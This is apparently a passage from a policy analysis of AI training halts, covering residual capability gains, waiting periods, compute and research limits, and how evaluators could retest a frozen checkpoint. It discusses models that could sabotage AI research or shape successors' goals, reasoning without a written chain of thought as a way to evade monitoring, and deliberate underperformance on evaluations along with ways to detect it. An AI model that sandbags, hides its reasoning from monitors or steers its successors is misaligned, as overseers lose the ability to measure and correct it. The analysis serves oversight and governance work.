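| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

A fourfold gain in capability converts to fewer months if the developer was progressing quickly before the halt, but that does not make the system any safer. Analysts should therefore report the gain as well as the months, especially when comparing halts that began in different years.

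The pace may also change again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update of early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. In November the pace was still tenfold. Figures for public models may also slightly understate a company's internal pace. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times after METR included unreleased models.

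Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is about 13 months of progress at the November pace. METR's older tasks were unreliable above 16 hours. Its new tasks are harder, and public models have already reached 27 hours on them.

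The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error matters little to the formula, because it largely cancels in a comparison of two time horizons. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

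Test tasks may also exaggerate the pace of progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal records from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. That gap alone would not change the conversion, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If models improve more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon on real work corresponds to more than 3.6 months.

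A single measure also hides large differences between skills. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. A model's scores can also differ between programming and mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software on Epoch AI's index, and 166 overall.

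Some skills that matter for safety improve much more slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning, an ability that would make them harder to monitor. The best models succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. A fourfold gain in this skill would therefore equal two years of progress, rather than seven months. It would also be hard to achieve with frozen weights, because scaffolds and extra inference mostly work by letting a model write more.

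Other dangerous skills may improve greatly without any training. Suppose that during a halt someone connects a model to a new set of hacking tools, and it can then carry out attacks eight times as long, while its general time horizon rises by a fifth. At 3.6 months per doubling, these gains equal less than one month of progress in general ability but nearly 11 months in hacking. If hacking was the reason for the halt, the larger figure is the one to plan around, preferably recalculated using the doubling time for hacking ability before the halt.

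## Restricting the remaining activities and checking the effect

The table lists six restrictions that a government or company can add to a training halt if it finds residual progress too fast. None would do much to stop customers from building better scaffolds, because all six leave public models in service.

| Addition | Gain it mainly cuts | Main cost | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period for new models | Research help from the newest model | Slower research for weeks or months | Describing each upgrade as minor |
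| Limits on internal use | AI research by existing models | Less help with other technical work too | Paying an outside company to do the research |
| Cap on inference compute for research | More copies and longer reasoning | Less valuable use of some chips | Presenting research as customer service |
| Limits on experiments | New training methods and cheaper inference | Fewer safety experiments | Finding methods that need very little compute |
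| Ban on some algorithmic research | New methods, mostly stored gains | Less freedom of inquiry | Working in secret |
| Moving staff to safety work | Human ideas and supervision | Slower product development | Continuing capability work under a safety label |

### Waiting periods

Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The law would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", according to the text reproduced in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The law is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to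 soon.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work may still use the model during this period. Older models may still do any kind of research, in as many copies as the company can run. Both the law and the experiment restrict only research use, so neither would stop a company from selling the new model.

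Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would lead to a model Anthropic can no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. He thinks even this estimate is generous, because there may be far fewer than six generations and because it assumes no progress happens during a wait.

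The second assumption matters a great deal, since older models keep working. If a new model makes research x times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of w days delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/x) days

If each new model doubles the speed of research (x = 2), a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days, and six waits delay it by 42. If each model speeds up research by only 10% (x = 1.1), six waits delay progress by about eight days. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when each new model speeds up research greatly, which is also when self-improvement is most dangerous.

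Two sets of simulations give results in the same range. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also attribute the small effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

| Waiting period | Milestone | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
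| 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The two sets are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, the longer wait would set dangerous capabilities back by much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. It would still set them back further than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which gains only two or three days in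 Lifland's model.

Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports his argument that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the period. The article describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei also believes that companies copy one another's responsible practices when these attract recruits and customers, and that the leading company has the most influence. If so, part of the value of a short wait would come from rivals adopting it.

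He rejects stopping altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He objects in particular that Amodei recommends the longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that rivals will too. Lifland welcomes the 14 days, partly as practice, but wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

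The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Waiting periods can be one of several useful measures if a year or two of careful work is enough, but even a 90-day wait achieves little if the work takes decades. Amodei's concern about competition explains why Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up a large part of a lead over China that he puts at 6 to 12 months, and might put Anthropic behind its American rivals.

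A waiting period would also be easy to weaken. A company could release a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could declare a checkpoint finished to start the waiting period, then keep training it. A safety team could use the new model to write software that capability researchers also find useful. A law would need to define a new model in measurable terms and include a rule for checkpoints that companies use before training ends.

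A waiting period before new models can be used for research would have almost no effect if all frontier training were halted, because it would only delay the use of models finished just before the halt. It would have more effect if only pretraining were halted, because reinforcement learning would keep producing better versions of existing models.

### Limits on internal use

A stricter rule would keep the best models out of AI research for longer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. This would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor's goals to match its own. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

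The nine-month rule would lapse nine months after the last frontier model finished training, because every existing model would then be old enough to use. A long halt would need either a fixed ceiling on the capability of models used for research, which the AI Futures Project mentions as an alternative, or a list of models that companies may not use. The effect on existing systems would be modest, about half a month of effective latency in the middle estimate, but stored gains would also build up more slowly.

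To enforce such a limit, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. That is easy when the model designs a training run and much harder when it speeds up a database that researchers happen to use. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

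A company could also get around the limit by hiring a contractor to do the research with the public version of the same model, so the rule would have to cover commissioned work as well as in-house work. OpenAI's 2026 pauses show that a company can take its best models out of most research within days, with exceptions such as security testing.

### Limits on inference and experiments

The AI Futures Project's main proposal for a lasting slowdown restricts how companies use their computing power. They would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Only 5% would be left for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with both. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a full pause, because any chips not serving customers would have to stand idle.

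This approach is cheaper for companies than shutting down chips, since they can sell most of the output. But customers can do AI research too. A customer could generate training data with the model and sell it to the developer, or the developer could train on records of customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both, and would have auditors check that the outside customers are real. Even with a 100% customer share, companies could generate training data in advance, and people could still find cheaper ways to run models.

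*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that if a company had a tenth as much computing power for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, its progress towards far more capable AI would be about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. At OpenAI's 2024 spending levels, research and development took 74% of computing power. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share for research and development would fall to 10%. That is about a sevenfold cut, which would make progress somewhat less than six times slower.

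A halt would already have stopped the final training runs, so a government can't count that part of the slowdown twice. The rest of the slowdown depends on how much research relies on computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. In that model, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, so AI can't keep improving rapidly through better software alone. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. If extra AI labour can replace experiments, limiting experiments alone will achieve less than the model predicts, and a regulator would have to limit research inference as well.

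*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes one cap on a company's total research compute, a progressive tax on use below the cap, and a separate limit on each training run to make evasion harder. The caps are for dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned AI, and the tax is for social harms that grow gradually. A single total lets a company divide its allowance between experiments and AI researchers as it likes, and means auditors do not have to classify every job.

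Like a limit on training runs, a cap on research compute would need regular revision. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability kept falling 3.2-fold a year, a regulator would have to cut the research allowance by more than two-thirds every year just to keep the amount of AI labour constant.

### The 2025 draft agreement and its ban on research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as capping training at 10^24 operations and post-training at 10^23. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list.

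To make these limits enforceable, countries would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The arrangement is much weaker against illegal fine-tuning, because the same chips could reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about ten weeks.

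Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They call such bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for this one:

- Steady improvements in efficiency would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.
- A sudden discovery could raise capability with little warning, especially one that made better use of inference or fine-tuning.
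- A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, so the limits on compute would not contain it.

The ban might still let people improve many scaffolds, an important source of residual progress. This would happen if the research rules follow the treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models, which covers model designs, data, optimisation and training algorithms but excludes methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately restrict more research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

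Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan works best if governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If existing models could already cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. This seriously limits the plan's usefulness for a halt that begins only after a finished model is found to have a dangerous ability.

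Enforcing the research ban would depend on watching people. By the paper's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs they approve, since these would be evidence of secret research.

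Chip records would be much less useful for this purpose. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the discoveries in Barnett's survey, and the treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have real leverage over AI because it needs large amounts of compute from a specialised supply chain, though the paper remains doubtful that international restraint is feasible. Governments would have little of this leverage over a theorist who needs only a few chips.

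Because the ban depends on watching people, it also threatens freedom of inquiry. Governments would track researchers who had done nothing wrong, and officials would decide which scientific questions people could study. The draft's definition of AI may also be too broad, as its authors admit. They expect the ban to be fairly wide within AI but hope it would do almost no damage to other fields. The precedents they cite include restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

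An authoritarian government could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestricted race would be much more dangerous to freedom, because it would probably leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

This reply is persuasive if the alternative to the ban is an unrestricted race, but less so if it is a strict limit on compute that leaves research free. In the second case, the ban has to keep the compute limit effective for long enough to outweigh the ban's drawbacks, and whether it can depends on how far small models can improve. The evidence on that is still too weak to decide, so a government could reasonably start with limits on compute and test small models every year before restricting research.

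The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach to research, proposing that countries make all AI research public while delaying superintelligence until 2040. Publication makes secret projects easier to notice and reduces the reward for finding a new method, because competitors get it too. But it also spreads stored gains to everyone, including countries outside the agreement. If the agreement collapsed, many developers could resume training with the same improved methods.

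### Safety research needs the same resources

Most of these restrictions would also slow AI safety research. Researchers who want to know whether the best model deceives its users need access to that model, and they may have to train altered copies to find the cause. Monitoring thousands of AI agents also takes a lot of inference compute. A halt that prevented all this work would waste much of the time it gained. In Gan's illustrative scenario, nearly all the benefit of an early pause comes from the safety research that companies do during it.

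Existing models can also do useful defensive work. According to Parekh, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its own models found many of them. A complete ban on internal use would have prevented that. Anthropic's 14-day rule avoids the problem because it applies only to capability research.

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because it often makes models more capable. For example, OpenAI's alignment work produced InstructGPT's very large gain in following instructions. A method that helps a model notice its own mistakes makes it both safer and better at research. Many projects aim at both safety and capability, and companies know far more than regulators about what a project is really for.

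The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety work instead of asking officials to decide which work counts as safety. A company that used its safety allowance for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. The requirement would start at about 5% of computing power, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability research. It could rise to 25% once the rules were working. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold details, but the auditors would make sure any capability progress was disclosed.

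Publication has its own disadvantages. A company might keep its real production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. During a halt, publication could also let everyone gain from one company's useful discovery. The AI Futures Project considers it almost as good to have auditors privately confirm that the work concerns safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

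A practical exemption could depend on whether the work changes a frontier model's weights. Evaluating, monitoring and studying the inner workings of a frozen model can't produce a better checkpoint, though they may show people how to use the model better. A regulator could generally allow such work and require separate approval for experiments that train frontier models. The technical body that Scher and colleagues propose could similarly authorise exceptions for safety evaluations.

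They are much more sceptical of building stronger AI systems to solve the safety problem. Early systems may not be capable or trustworthy enough to do the research, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. This is an argument against exempting new frontier training, but it doesn't rule out using existing models.

Moving staff to safety work is the simplest way to favour safety without classifying every experiment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the more than 100 people now moving at Anthropic include several of its most senior capability leads. Losing their judgement may matter more than the headcount implies, because models are still poor at choosing research directions. By Greenblatt's formula, halving a company's research labour would slow software progress by about a third.

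Staff transfers are also easy to reverse. The same people can return to capability work with new ideas when the halt ends, and some may do similar work during the halt under another job title. Outsiders can't detect this from headcounts alone and would need to compare the projects these employees worked on before and after the move.

### Retesting the same checkpoint

A government needs some way to tell whether a halt and its additions have stopped capability from rising. The most direct test is to keep one checkpoint unchanged and measure what people can get it to do as time passes:

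1. On the day of the halt, evaluators save the best internal model and record a digital fingerprint of its weights, which would change if anyone altered them.
2. They test it with the best scaffold then available, a stated inference budget and private tasks, some of them far too hard for it.
3. Every few months, they repeat the original test and then change one factor at a time, first the scaffold and then the budget.
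4. Finally, they change both together to see how much the gains overlap.

The next table gives an invented example, six months into a halt. The entries are time horizons.

| | Original inference budget | Four times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 20 hours | 26 hours |
| Best current scaffold | 25 hours | 30 hours |

The better scaffold alone adds about a third of a doubling, and the larger budget alone adds slightly more. Together they add 0.58 doublings, about a sixth less than the sum of their separate gains. At the pre-halt pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, this equals about two months of progress. If the company can't afford the larger budget for ordinary work, the better estimate for that work is the gain from the scaffold alone, just over one month.

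Repeating the original test is a useful control. If the same checkpoint, scaffold and budget give a higher score than before, the model hasn't improved. The tasks may have become easier, perhaps because the model can now find the answers online, or the change may be due to chance.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a more detailed version of this test but have not run it. Evaluators would hold the model fixed, add scaffold abilities one at a time, and measure how much the agent improves with each round of revising its work. They would also count the tasks that the agent can solve at least once in many attempts, which helps to show what a new tool has changed. If the tool raises the success rate only on tasks that the agent could sometimes solve before, it has made the agent more reliable. If the agent starts solving tasks on which it had always failed, the tool may have extended what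 the model can do.

A single flat result doesn't show that progress has stopped for good. By their argument, a rewritten scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do, so progress could level off for six months and start again when someone builds a new tool. A new tool may not restart progress, so auditors who respond to every major scaffold change should expect some false alarms.

Slow progress is also hard to distinguish from none. If capability continued to grow at a quarter of the earlier pace, time horizons would double every 14.4 months, rising by about 10% in two months and 33% in six. If a test can be wrong by 20% in either direction, evaluators would need at least six months of results, and preferably more, to say with any confidence that progress had stopped.

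The result also depends on how much effort goes into the test. A team that spends two days on a new scaffold may find no improvement, while a company's engineers would find a large one. Evaluators should therefore use the company's best internal scaffold as well as the best public ones, and could offer prizes to outside developers. They should also test dangerous skills such as hacking separately from general ability.

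A company that wanted to end a halt or avoid tighter limits might deliberately make its model do badly on evaluations. The AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Evaluators would have to fine-tune a separate copy of the model, and the rules of the halt would have to allow this.

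No test of a frozen model can detect stored gains. To track them, evaluators could train a small model every six months, using the best known methods and the same amount of compute each time, and compare it with earlier ones. Similarly, the draft treaty's technical body would evaluate the medium-sized models that countries continue to train. If these improved quickly, a government would know that its compute limit was becoming less effective and that capabilities might jump sharply if frontier training resumed.

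### What safety frameworks require

Companies' safety frameworks were not designed for a period without new models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that, under current frameworks, companies test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments around training. A company could therefore rewrite a scaffold between assessments without anyone examining the result.

Earlier frameworks differed on what should prompt an evaluation. Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation work. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered agent systems that substantially advanced the frontier, including those used only internally,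 and major changes in how the company deployed an existing model.

Of these, Anthropic's six-month condition would have worked best during a halt, because it depended on time passing and not on new training. OpenAI's rule could also have covered a much better scaffold, but only if someone in the company judged the change substantial. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. Neither might happen during a long halt, in which case no assessment would be required. A halt should therefore require retests at fixed intervals, and an extra one whenever a company gives its agents an important new tool or much more computing power.

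### What outside evaluators would need to see

Public information is not enough to carry out these checks. A company's best scaffold may be secret, and its use of chips almost certainly is. Evaluators would need:

- the saved checkpoint, its fingerprint and a list of all newer models and versions, including unreleased ones;
- the company's best internal scaffolds, with a record of when each one changed;
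- records of how much computing power goes to training, experiments, internal inference and customers;
- samples of what models do inside the company, so that evaluators can judge whether it counts as AI research;
- private interviews with staff, and legal protection for anyone who reports a breach.

Computing records quickly show whether a company has started a large training run or expanded its use of AI researchers, but not whether an experiment concerns safety or a customer is secretly doing research for the developer. Samples of the models' work help answer those questions, but they may contain trade secrets or customers' private data. Evaluators could use AI systems to search the records and report only suspected breaches, then delete the systems' memory.

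The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with the same access as privileged employees, backed by harsh penalties and whistleblower protection, could enforce domestic limits. An agreement between countries would need stronger evidence, because a government could interfere with the equipment. One option is a network tap, a device that records traffic between chips and can help show whether they are training a model or only running one.

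Evaluators also need the right to report what they find. Anthropic had a reasonable ground for redacting parts of METR's public report, but a regulator deciding whether to tighten or lift a halt would need to see the kind of evidence that was redacted. The law should let evaluators give the regulator an unredacted report and publish a shorter one.
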